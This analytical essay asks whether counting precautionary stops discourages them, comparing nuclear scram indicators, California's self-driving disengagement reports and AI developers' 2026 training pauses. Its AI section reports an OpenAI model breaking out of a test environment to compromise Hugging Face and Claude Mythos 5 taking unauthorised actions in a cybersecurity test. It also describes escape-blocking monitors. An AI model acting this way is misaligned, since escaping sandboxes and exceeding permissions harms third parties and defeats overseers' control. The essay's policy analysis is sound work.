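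A formal penalty for manual scrams cannot explain either crew's delay. In 1988 and 1994, neither the NRC's indicator nor INPO's counted manual scrams, so an early manual trip would have improved the plant's figures by preventing an automatic one.

Zack Pate's broader worry, that plant staff would come to see any scram as a failure, could still apply to these cases. So could the wish to keep producing electricity, since an owner loses output after a scram whether or not the scram is counted. Over the past five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to 95 percent power after a scram, according to NukeWorker, although that average includes scrams caused by serious faults.

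### Forty-four minutes at Grand Gulf

On 17 June 2016, Grand Gulf was running at about 65 percent power while operators tested the valves that admit steam to its turbine. They had closed one stop valve for the test when a second closed unexpectedly at 2:12 a.m. The valves still controlling the steam began to open and close repeatedly, and the reactor's power, pressure and water level rose and fell with them.

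Accounts differ on how far the power swung. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives a range of 63 to 76 percent of full power. Entergy's review, in the NRC log, gives 58 to 86 percent for the first four minutes. The NRC's inspectors identified three periods in which the swings exceeded 20 percent.

During those first four minutes, the operator at the controls asked the control room supervisor whether the core itself had become unstable. He recommended reducing power or scramming the reactor. The supervisor concluded that the valves were causing the swings and decided to try reopening the one the crew had closed. The shift manager agreed, as did an operations manager who was there to oversee the night's work. At about 2:30 the grid dispatcher called to ask whether the crew realised that the plant was disturbing the grid. The shift manager said they did and were working to stabilise it.

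The valve would not reopen. At 2:51 the crew began inserting four control rods to lower the power. This made the swings smaller but faster, which brought them into the range the reactor's oscillation monitor could detect. The monitor tripped the reactor at 2:56.

For 44 minutes, the swings were large enough for the grid dispatcher to notice but did not trigger an automatic trip. Counting manual scrams discourages precautionary trips most in situations like this.

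### Why the crew did not trip the reactor

Entergy's reviewers concluded that the crew believed the reactor was safe and thought they were acting cautiously. Reactor engineers had checked three times that the fuel was within its limits, but the check is reliable only when power is steady. The supervisor had set a limit for turbine temperatures but none for the reactor's power, pressure or water level. All the operators interviewed said they had not realised how much time was passing.

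The crew also planned to scram the reactor if inserting the rods did not stop the swings. This suggests the crew was too absorbed in fixing the valve, since people determined to keep a scram off the plant's record would have been less likely to plan one.

The reviewers mainly criticised management for not preparing shift managers for abnormal situations in which no scram was imminent. Crews had practised handling known faults with written procedures, but not deciding what to do without a procedure. Their training had covered the Salem event, but mainly as a lesson about clogged intakes. Operators had to discuss what went wrong at Salem and list the Grand Gulf procedures for similar blockages, but they did not practise deciding to trip the reactor.

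One of the reviewers' findings comes closer to what critics of scram counts feared. They wrote that past "success", which they defined as "no manual SCRAM required", had conditioned operators to keep the reactor running through turbine-control problems. The turbine controls had been unreliable since at least 2005. The crew thought it could fix the problem with steps that had worked in 2015, but this fault had a different cause.

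A crew could learn to define success this way because of a scram count, the cost of lost electricity or pride in its skill. The reviewers' safety culture checklist covered incentives, sanctions and rewards, and they recorded no issues under that heading. This is some evidence against the scram-count explanation, but it would be stronger from a more independent team. The plant's regulatory assurance manager led the review and also represented Entergy in a dispute with the NRC over how to count the event, though the team included outside consultants.

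The review is inconsistent about whether anyone pressed for a scram. Its timeline includes the operator's early recommendation, but according to another passage, the operators did not advocate one. A third passage may reconcile the two: it describes an operator who at first thought the crew should scram the reactor but did not do so. Plant rules allowed him to trip the reactor on his own authority. He probably deferred to his supervisors, and he might have done so however scrams were counted.

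The shift manager and the supervisor also faced consequences for waiting. The day after the event, Entergy took them off watch duty until they had gone through interviews and simulator tests. Most managers thought the crew should have scrammed the reactor, but some senior managers considered the attempts to reopen the valve appropriate.

In 2011, INPO identified another possible cause of slow responses. As plants became more reliable, their operators had fewer chances to deal with serious disturbances. This lack of practice could make crews slower to trip the reactor even as scram counts fell and nobody felt pressure to avoid trips.

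The NRC has also tended to attribute operators' errors to weak basic skills. Its slide deck *Lapses in Operator Fundamentals* includes examples of operators who changed the wrong setting on a voltage regulator and on a pressure controller in 2019. Better training is a sensible response to such mistakes, but an inspector who looks only for gaps in skill may not ask whether a crew had a reason to wait.

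### Did the rules require a scram?

The NRC's special inspection team found that the Grand Gulf crew had failed to recognise that swings of 10 percent required an immediate shutdown, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Owners had adopted that requirement after LaSalle.

Entergy's reviewers described the rules as less clear. The crew had considered the procedure for core instability but ruled it out because, on the plant's chart of power against water flow, the reactor was outside the region where instability was known to occur. No specific procedure covered a failure of the pressure controls, but operators had general instructions to put the plant in a safe condition when equipment behaved unexpectedly.

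The NRC's inspection report for July to September 2016 supports Entergy on the missing procedure. The blog post *One wonders how long the NRC was seeing this?* (2016) reproduces the report's summary. The inspectors recorded a violation, without formally citing the plant, because it had no procedure for a pressure-control malfunction. They noted that the operators did not scram the reactor manually, but attributed this to the missing procedure rather than reluctance. They also faulted the plant for not noticing the gap after a similar event in 2015.

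The special inspection led to three violations, all for events in September 2016, which were also the events the NRC (2016) described when it announced the inspection. If the crew had clearly broken a scram procedure in June, one would expect a violation like the one from 2003. The crew probably had room for judgement, so a penalty for scrams could have affected its decision, but neither the inspectors nor Entergy's reviewers reported that this happened.

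Another finding in the quarterly report shows how the NRC's ratings can understate a failure to trip. On 3 July, Grand Gulf's managers wrote instructions for any further power swings, including the points at which operators should act, but did not give them to the operators on shift. The inspectors rated this lapse Green because it "did not cause a reactor trip". That test suits mistakes that cause needless scrams, but it works badly for a lapse like this one, which was likely to make a scram come too late.

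### How NRC staff proposed to count the delay

Entergy wanted the June event to count once, as an unplanned scram. The NRC's inspectors thought it should count as unplanned power changes too.

In a draft reply in the NRC log, agency staff identified three errors. The first, an equipment failure combined with an inadequate test procedure, started the swings. The other two were decisions at 2:27 and 2:49 to keep trying to reopen the valve when the crew could have scrammed the reactor or begun a shutdown. The staff proposed to count each error as an unplanned power change and the automatic trip as a scram.

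Grand Gulf's reactor ran for 4,602.4 hours in 2016, so three power changes would have added about 4.6 to a rate that turns White above 6.0. If the crew had scrammed the reactor in the first few minutes, the plant would probably have reported one scram and no power changes.

The draft would therefore have penalized waiting more than tripping promptly, the reverse of the usual incentive. The staff could do this because the plant's computers had recorded every power swing and investigators had reconstructed the crew's decisions. The staff limited the reply to this one event. If a crew spends ten minutes doubting a gauge while the reactor runs steadily, there is no power change to count.

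### Crews that tripped anyway

Grand Gulf's operators, by contrast, shut the reactor down "as a precautionary measure" on 12 December 2018 after noticing an unexpected rise in power, the NRC (2018) reported. They did so even though the plant was already under pressure because the NRC had written to Entergy in November about its White indicator for power changes, according to E&E News.

If the crew used a manual scram, it also made the difference between Green and White on the scram indicator, so the penalty was close to its highest. The crew shut down the reactor anyway, and training may have helped. After the 2016 event, Entergy had planned simulator exercises in which crews had to make cautious decisions without a procedure.

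Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, is a weaker example. In 2015 the NRC moved the plant to Column 4 of its action matrix, the lowest rating for a plant that may still operate (ExchangeMonitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2016). POWER's *Pilgrim Plagued With More Unplanned Shutdowns* describes a later manual scram on 6 September, when a problem with the feedwater controls made the water level too high. The operators scrammed the reactor despite the plant's poor rating. But the rising water might soon have caused an automatic trip, and one more scram may have mattered little to a plant already in Column 4.

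### A study that could settle the question

The most direct test would compare crews at plants close to the White threshold with crews at plants far from it. Simply counting their manual scrams would not work, because too few reactors are close to the threshold. US reactors have averaged 41 scrams a year over the last five full years. If these occurred at random among 93 reactors, only about one reactor at any time would have three or more on its recent record, and about six would have two. Scrams cluster at troubled plants, so the real numbers are probably somewhat higher, but still small.

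Researchers could learn more from each event by measuring how long the crew waited. Plant computers record when pressure or water level first departs from normal and when the reactor trips. The sample would have to include disturbances that ended without a scram, since those include the cases where holding back succeeded in avoiding one. If scram counts make crews hesitate, crews at plants near the scram-count threshold should wait longer than others in similar events.

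Plants near the threshold also tend to have worse equipment, which could make their faults harder to diagnose. Researchers could control for this by comparing waiting times just before and just after an old scram drops out of the indicator, which happens on the first day of a quarter. Suppose a plant has three recent scrams, and the oldest drops out on 1 April. Another scram on 31 March would turn the plant White, but one a day later would leave it Green, with the same crews and equipment. A difference in waiting times would be good evidence of an effect, although researchers would need many years of events to detect it.

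A simulator trial would be quicker. Crews at Grand Gulf already train about every seven weeks, including time in the simulator at each session. Researchers could give crews a fault like the one in June 2016, with no clear procedure and no automatic trip approaching. They would tell a random half of the crews that the plant has three scrams on its record and that a manual scram will count, and tell the rest that manual scrams are exempt. If 60 percent of the crews told about the exemption tripped the reactor within ten minutes but only 45 percent of the others did, about 170 crews in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference.

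A clear difference would be strong evidence that counting manual scrams changes decisions. Finding no difference would be less convincing evidence that it doesn't, because crews in a simulator know that instructors are watching and that a scram there has no effect on the plant.

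## What happened when California counted interventions in self-driving cars?

Companies that build self-driving cars are AI developers, and for more than a decade California published how often each company's test cars dropped out of self-driving mode. Reporters and investors used the figures to rank the companies. Critics warned that the ranking rewarded companies whose safety drivers waited before taking over, but they gave no example of a driver doing this. In April 2026 the state replaced the count with several other counts, saying it wanted data on failures rather than on cautious driving.

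### What companies had to report

A safety driver in a test car watches the road and takes control if the software gets into difficulty. Engineers call the switch out of self-driving mode a disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined it as a switch made when the technology failed or when safe operation required the driver to take over. The count therefore combined stops by the machine and stops by a person, as the NRC's scram indicator does.

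In 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced a rule that required each company to report its disengagements and self-driving miles once a year and to describe what had led to each disengagement. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists what the reports left out, including simulation, private roads, testing in other states and commercial service under a deployment permit. According to The Robot Report (2021), the company Kaizr lost its licence in February 2021 because it had tested on the road without submitting a report.

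The rule set no maximum number of disengagements, so no total automatically brought a penalty. But California DMV officials wrote in their *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that they used the reports to discuss development work with companies, and would also use them when a company applied to test cars without a driver.

### How the reports became a ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives a number that anyone can compare. Claims Journal, an insurance news site, published several of these figures for 2019. Aurora's figure comes from the rate in Urmson (2020), *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report*.

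| Company | Miles per disengagement, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 12,221 |
| Zoox | about 1,700 |
| Apple | about 118 |
| Aurora | about 94 |

Waymo's figure is about 140 times Aurora's, but the companies tested on different roads, in different traffic and for different purposes, so Waymo's cars were not necessarily 140 times better. A DMV spokesman told Claims Journal that the state did not intend the reports for comparing companies. People used them that way anyway because they had little other information. Analysts had valued Waymo at more than $100 billion, and investors wanted to know which company was ahead.

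Each disengagement matters more to a company near the top of such a ranking. Suppose a company drives 800,000 miles and reports 20 disengagements, or one every 40,000 miles. If its drivers had not taken over in five of those cases, the figure would have been one every 53,000 miles or so. Aurora had roughly 142 disengagements in 2019, so five fewer would have improved its figure by only about 4 percent.

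### Why a low count could reward waiting

Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive and a former head of Google's self-driving team, told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive". A driver deciding whether to take over would feel pressure to keep the number low. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, made the same objection and added that a company's figures might get worse if it trained its drivers to be more careful.

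Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, thought the state was measuring the wrong thing. In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), he argued that the public had an interest in whether testing was safe, not in how good the prototypes were. A prototype that makes many mistakes is no danger if its driver corrects all of them. In *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022), he wrote that companies should tell drivers to disengage "if anything seems at all scary", and that nobody should penalise them for it.

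Disengagement counts can include precautionary takeovers, as Aurora's practice shows. *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) described two main types of disengagement. In a "reactionary" one, the driver takes over because the car seems about to do something unsafe or is driving badly. In a "policy" one, the driver takes over before the software has done anything wrong, because the car is approaching a situation it has not learned to handle. Aurora's drivers used to do this before every left turn across oncoming traffic.

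A policy disengagement closely resembles a precautionary trip, but a test car can be driving itself again within a minute, while a reactor takes days to return to service. Because stopping the test loses so little time, a driver should need very little doubt to justify it, and even a small penalty for stopping could raise the required level of doubt several times over. However, the driver may be hurt if the car crashes, which is a strong reason not to wait.

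### What the companies stood to gain

Most of the public criticism came from companies that had to file the reports, and they had commercial reasons to want an unflattering number dropped. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in self-driving vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of their objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies were not adequately explaining their disengagements.

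Cruise's behaviour supports his suspicion. In January 2020 its co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. He said Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. A year later, Cruise announced on its blog that it had averaged one "reportable disengagement" per 28,520 miles in 2020, and one per 60,000 miles or more in the second half.

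But Waymo and Cruise attacked the measure even though they had the two best figures in the 2019 comparison, so self-interest does not explain all of the criticism. Even a leading company could lose its place for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Templeton, Waymo's figure later dropped sharply, and the company attributed the drop to its move to a new vehicle.

Aurora also appears to have tolerated a poor figure. It reported 11.5 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2018 and 10.6 in 2019, and Urmson wrote that the rate had stayed level "by design", in keeping with the company's approach to testing. This is some evidence that a company could resist the pressure, but Aurora was shifting most of its testing to simulation, so it had less to lose than a company about to sell rides.

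### The case for publishing the figures

Without the reports, the public would have known much less. Fenwick (2020), a law firm, criticised them at length but acknowledged that other states required almost no reporting and that some companies' voluntary safety reports were more like advertising. Claims Journal called California's figures the only standardised public measure of the technology in the United States. Arizona and Florida had attracted testing partly because they required no disclosure.

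Some people who found the reports inadequate asked for better ones. In an earlier round of rulemaking on driverless testing, a commenter urged the California DMV to make companies report disengagements more specifically and consistently, according to the department's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive wanted policymakers to specify when a safety driver should take over. A 2024 bill in the California Legislature, *AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to cars already in commercial service. As of February 2026, the DMV still did not require that.

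More detail would have helped readers distinguish a cautious takeover from a serious failure. But the headline number would have stayed the same as long as reporters kept dividing miles by disengagements.

### How events could stay out of the count

The definition depended on whether safe operation "required" the driver to take over, and a company could decide that afterwards. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* notes critics' complaint that this left "wiggle room" to withhold events. According to Templeton, the more sophisticated teams used a simulator to find out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. He suspected that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only the takeovers that had been necessary.

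The best official evidence of this gap is in the DMV's 2025 proposal. It would have required companies to report disengagements whether or not their simulations predicted a crash, including those a company "later determines through simulation" to have been unnecessary. The department did not name any company or estimate how many events had gone unreported. Cruise's phrase "reportable disengagement" also suggests that the company knew of others it did not have to report.

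For 2019, Tesla reported a single 12-mile trip and no disengagements. By 2022 its customers were using Full Self-Driving Beta on public roads and had to supervise it constantly. Tesla told the state that this was a driver-assistance system, which the rule exempted, so none of those customers' interventions counted. Templeton, who used the product, estimated that its figures would have been among the poorer ones. He noted that when Uber tried the same argument, the DMV made it back down.

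Companies that did report used vague descriptions. Fenwick found that Toyota's research institute labelled almost all of its disengagements "Safety Driver proactive disengagement", which could mean nearly anything. Other companies wrote "planned testing disengagements" or "perception discrepancy", and a "perception discrepancy" could be either a precaution or a dangerous software fault.

Filtering by simulation had one advantage for safety. If a driver took over and the simulator showed that the car would have been fine, the company could leave the event out, so the driver's caution did not raise its count. The drawback was that the company ran the simulator and judged the result. A company that asked only whether the car would have hit something could also leave out a case where the car would have run a red light on an empty street. Templeton proposed separate categories for crashes, traffic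 violations without a crash and misplaced concern, but he thought companies would not apply them consistently without audits.

### Did safety drivers wait?

Urmson, Koopman and Templeton all argued from incentives. None of them cited a driver who had delayed taking over, an instruction to delay, or measurements showing that takeovers had become slower. The DMV's explanations of its reform do not mention such evidence either.

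Crash records give some reassurance. Templeton wrote in 2022 that safety drivers were working very well and that accidents were extremely rare. Waymo had reported 23 minor collisions in San Francisco, about one per 117,000 miles of testing, which he considered similar to the rate for human drivers. Fenwick counted 24 collision reports from all companies in the first part of 2020, and in nearly all of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car.

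These records suggest that widespread, dangerous delay is unlikely, but they would not show milder hesitation, because a driver who takes control a second late usually still avoids a crash.

There are more signs that companies chose easier roads. Vogt said the measure encouraged this, and Fenwick reports that some people in the industry accused competitors of making their test miles easier over time to simulate progress. These accusations are also weak evidence because they came from rivals. But testing in a quiet suburb is a less risky way to improve the figure than asking a driver to hold back from intervening, so a company under pressure would probably try it first.

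Only California published the count, so a company that tested the same software there and in Arizona could have checked directly whether the count made drivers hesitate. It could have compared how long drivers in each state waited to take over in similar situations, such as when another car cut in ahead. If the count had that effect, the drivers in California should have waited longer.

### The state reverses its proposal

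The last annual reports on record cover December 2024 to November 2025, when companies logged more than 9 million test miles, about three times the 2019 total. When the DMV published them in February 2026, it was already preparing to abolish annual reporting.

The DMV had first planned the opposite. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), a carmakers' trade group, saw a draft in October 2024 and objected that the required disengagement data would be burdensome. In April 2025 the DMV nevertheless proposed monthly reports that would include every takeover a test driver considered appropriate. Companies could have left out only expected disengagements, such as those in a planned test. This would have closed the simulation gap, but it would also have counted every precautionary takeover.

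After the industry collectively opposed the plan, the California DMV replaced disengagements with a narrower count of system failures, which companies had recommended, in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025). The state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

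The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) confirms that the agency has eliminated the disengagement report. Officials accepted the companies' argument that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons, so the count is a poor measure of how well the system works. They wanted data that reflected real performance problems "rather than operational decisions or conservative safety practices".

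That argument is about what the number means. The DMV did not say that the count had made drivers hesitate to take over, although leaving precautionary takeovers out of the count also removes the reason to hesitate. The DMV also described the old rule too broadly. It wrote that companies had been required to report any deactivation, including precautionary ones, but the legal definition covered only failures and takeovers that safety required.

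Companies had 120 days after the rules took effect to start filing the new monthly reports. If that period started on the day of approval, it ended in late August 2026. Unless the DMV collects one more disengagement report, the public record will have a gap of about nine months.

### What California counts now

Companies must also report their mileage, their crashes and any police notices of traffic violations. The table shows how caution affects the three new measures that most resemble the old one.

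| Measure | What counts | Effect of caution |
|---|---|---|
| System failure (car with a safety driver) | The driver takes over because a malfunction stops the software from driving reliably | A takeover without a malfunction does not count |
| Immobilisation (car without a driver) | The car cannot continue and a person has to move it | A cautious stop counts if the car cannot resume |
| Hard braking | Speed falls by at least 3 metres per second, with braking above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | An early takeover may prevent the event |

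The first measure protects a driver who takes over on suspicion alone. It still gives a driver a reason to wait when something has malfunctioned, because the company has nothing to report if the system recovers without a takeover. The NRC had found the same weakness in the replacement scram count it tested in 2000.

The company also has to decide whether a malfunction caused the takeover. If every component works as designed but the car starts a lane change at a bad moment, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The DMV can ask for more information about a failure, but it may never learn of one that the company doesn't report.

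Counting immobilisations could discourage companies from designing cars that stop when in doubt. But the state has a safety reason to count them, because a stationary car can itself be dangerous. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), described firefighters arriving at an overturned vehicle to find as many as five or six self-driving cars stopped nearby. City crews had sometimes waited up to 90 minutes for a company to send someone to a stuck car.

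SFMTA also warned that companies could avoid reporting some of these events. The draft it reviewed set no time limit for remote help, so a car might block a street for half an hour without its operator classing it as unable to continue. The agency supported the reporting of hard braking but asked the DMV to reconsider the 35 mph cut-off, because very few San Francisco streets have a speed limit that high and more self-driving had taken place in the city than anywhere else in the state.

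## Which measures could penalise an AI developer for pausing?

California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report safety incidents but not pauses, so their rules are not a direct equivalent of a scram count. But a pause could worsen other figures that customers and investors watch, especially capability rankings and revenue growth. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading American developer, dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, and it cited competition rather than any particular measure as the reason. Anthropic and its rival OpenAI still paused some training that summer.

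The table shows how a voluntary halt, a developer's own decision to stop or suspend work as a precaution, could affect six measures.

| Measure | If the developer halts | If it carries on and nothing goes wrong | Who may act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | No direct effect | No effect | Regulators, customers |
| Uptime guarantee | Worse if it withdraws a model in use | No effect | Customers |
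| Capability ranking | Worse if rivals continue | Same or better | Customers, investors |
| Number of releases | Worse if the halt delays a release | Better | Customers, investors |
| Revenue growth | Worse if the halt delays a product | Better | Shareholders, lenders |
| Safety scorecard | Depends on the criteria | Depends on the criteria | Job applicants, policymakers |

### Incident reports

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, sets a 72-hour limit. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm.

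All three apply only when something has gone wrong. A developer that stops a training run on suspicion alone has nothing to report, and if stopping prevents an incident, its record will be better than if it had carried on. Judging developers by incident reports therefore rewards caution, much as counting automatic scrams rewards an early manual trip.

Counts of reported incidents can discourage a developer from pausing to look for trouble, because incidents can't be reported until someone notices them. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Suppose two developers each had four undetected incidents. If one halts its tests for a week to search its logs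 and finds all four, while the other keeps working and finds one, the more careful developer will have the worse record.

News coverage can also add a pause to a company's record. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that classifies news articles about harm from AI. One entry, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), covers both the breach and OpenAI's response. It counts as an incident because of the breach. But if later articles about a pause produced more entries, ranking companies by their number of entries would penalise them for the response.

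### Uptime guarantees

A business that builds a product on an AI model may want a contract guaranteeing that the model will be available, for example, 99.9 percent of the time. That allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. If the developer withdraws the model for one day because it suspects a fault, availability for the month falls to 96.7 percent, and the developer may owe the customer a refund. If it leaves the model running and nothing happens, it owes nothing.

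An uptime guarantee does not discourage a developer from pausing training, because customers are not using the model yet. If the developer withdraws a model already in use, it may be able to move customers to an older one, or the contract may exempt safety suspensions. The halts that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in 2026 mainly concerned training, testing and new releases, so they provide little evidence about whether uptime guarantees discourage such withdrawals.

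### Capability rankings and releases

A capability ranking penalises a pause only if rivals keep going. If every leading developer stopped for six weeks, the order would stay the same. By contrast, the NRC compares a nuclear plant's scram rate with fixed thresholds, so one plant's caution does not improve another's rating.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a six-week delay would use up half of it.

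Falling behind on quality seems to cost a developer money. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and calls this slow by the company's standards. He links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He does not list that summer's training pause among the causes, and a pause in training unreleased models would normally affect sales only later.

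Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it improves the software that detects misuse. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) lists this among the company's voluntary steps. A count of releases would not distinguish a developer holding back a finished model from one with nothing ready to release.

### What Anthropic told investors

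On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. In it, the company says its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. It also warns that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to "develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risk section takes up about 94 of roughly 300 pages. The section mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

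Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. It would admit outside evaluators, but it treated the other steps as matters for the whole industry. He also thought the company was claiming that it would lose to rivals unless its models could increasingly build their own successors. He thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic was willing to give up for safety. The company announced the six-week delay on its own five weeks after publishing the prospectus, so his reading was a poor guide to what it did next.

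The prospectus also shows that a pause can be expensive even if no measure penalises it. Mills reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. The company would still have to pay for chips that stand idle during a pause.

But a developer could use those chips for something else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that slows down by cutting research on new capabilities from 66 to 20 percent of its computing. Serving customers then takes 51 percent. If customers want the extra capacity, revenue could rise at first, and the cost would appear later if the company's models fell behind.

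Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. It now faces shareholder pressure to make profits, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei told an interviewer on the first day of trading that the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but was choosing 90 while it worked out how to do so safely.

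Parekh, citing Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), notes that the shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is evidence against a large immediate penalty from shareholders, but it does not show that they welcomed the delay, because Amodei made several other announcements in the same essay and shares move for many reasons.

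### Safety scorecards

Outside groups also grade developers on safety. A pause could raise a developer's grade, but it is unclear how much the developer would gain from that. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, reports that one of Anthropic's grades fell to 1.7 in October 2025 and stayed there while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion, so the low grade evidently did not deter investors.

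A developer scored on its written policies could also gain marks for promising to pause even if it never does, and lose marks for withdrawing the promise even if it later pauses. A developer that expected to lose marks for changing its policy might choose not to make the promise at all.

### The decisions of 2026

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that commitment in Version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

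The new policy replaced the commitment with nonbinding safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases. It still provided for delay, but only while Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and the risk was not yet contained.

In June, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but argued against pausing alone. According to Quartz (2026), it thought a pause by one developer would mainly change who was ahead. A credible slowdown would require several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, should set the rules.

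Both companies paused some work that summer despite these arguments. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. eWeek reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold after the two weeks.

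Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies that seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers to a rival.

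These pauses came after something had already gone wrong, so they were more like scrams made after an alarm than precautionary trips. They show that developers will sometimes stop even when stopping puts them at a disadvantage, but not how much doubt they need before they stop when nothing has gone wrong.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress across the industry but wrote that this did not mean halting training. Anthropic took only one of his three steps on its own, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The other two required cooperation between companies or governments.

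By late November, some insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further than Amodei had proposed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

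Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Their fear is not evidence that executives refused a particular halt because of a score. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". It also said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is the closest of these decisions to a precautionary trip. Lotz reports that Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

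Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security work but not for research to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and that he proposed that a future law set a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The companies gave safety, security and competition as their reasons for these decisions. None mentioned a ranking, an uptime guarantee or an incident count. This is only weak evidence that such measures have no effect, because a ranking is one way customers find out which company is ahead.

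### What changes without an automatic trip

In the reactor model, q was the chance of an automatic trip if the operator waited. For an AI developer, q is the chance that something other than the developer's decision stops the work. If no regulator or automatic system is ready to stop it, q is close to zero, and a developer that halts as a precaution bears the full loss from stopping and the full penalty.

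This example uses the same invented values as before: 1 for the loss from stopping, 2 for the penalty and 100 for the harm. With q at zero, a halt is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above 3 percent, compared with 1 percent if there were no penalty. The penalty therefore raises the threshold by two percentage points, compared with 0.2 for an operator with a 90 percent chance of an automatic trip, so it rules out a much wider range of precautionary halts.

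In practice q is not always zero, because governments can stop a developer. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) cites a CNBC report that a US export restriction forced Anthropic to halt its activities for two weeks, after which the company received limited permission to release Mythos 5. But an export restriction is a poor substitute for a reactor protection system, which responds within seconds to signs of trouble in the reactor itself.

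AI developers have begun to build automatic stops. Nolan reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the work if staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic has a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

These tools raise q for the problems they can detect. For problems they miss, q stays close to zero, as it does for a reactor fault that the protection system does not monitor. The developer also sets the tools' sensitivity. If pausing hurts the developer, its staff have a reason to set the alarm level too high, much like the technicians Zack Pate worried about in 1989.

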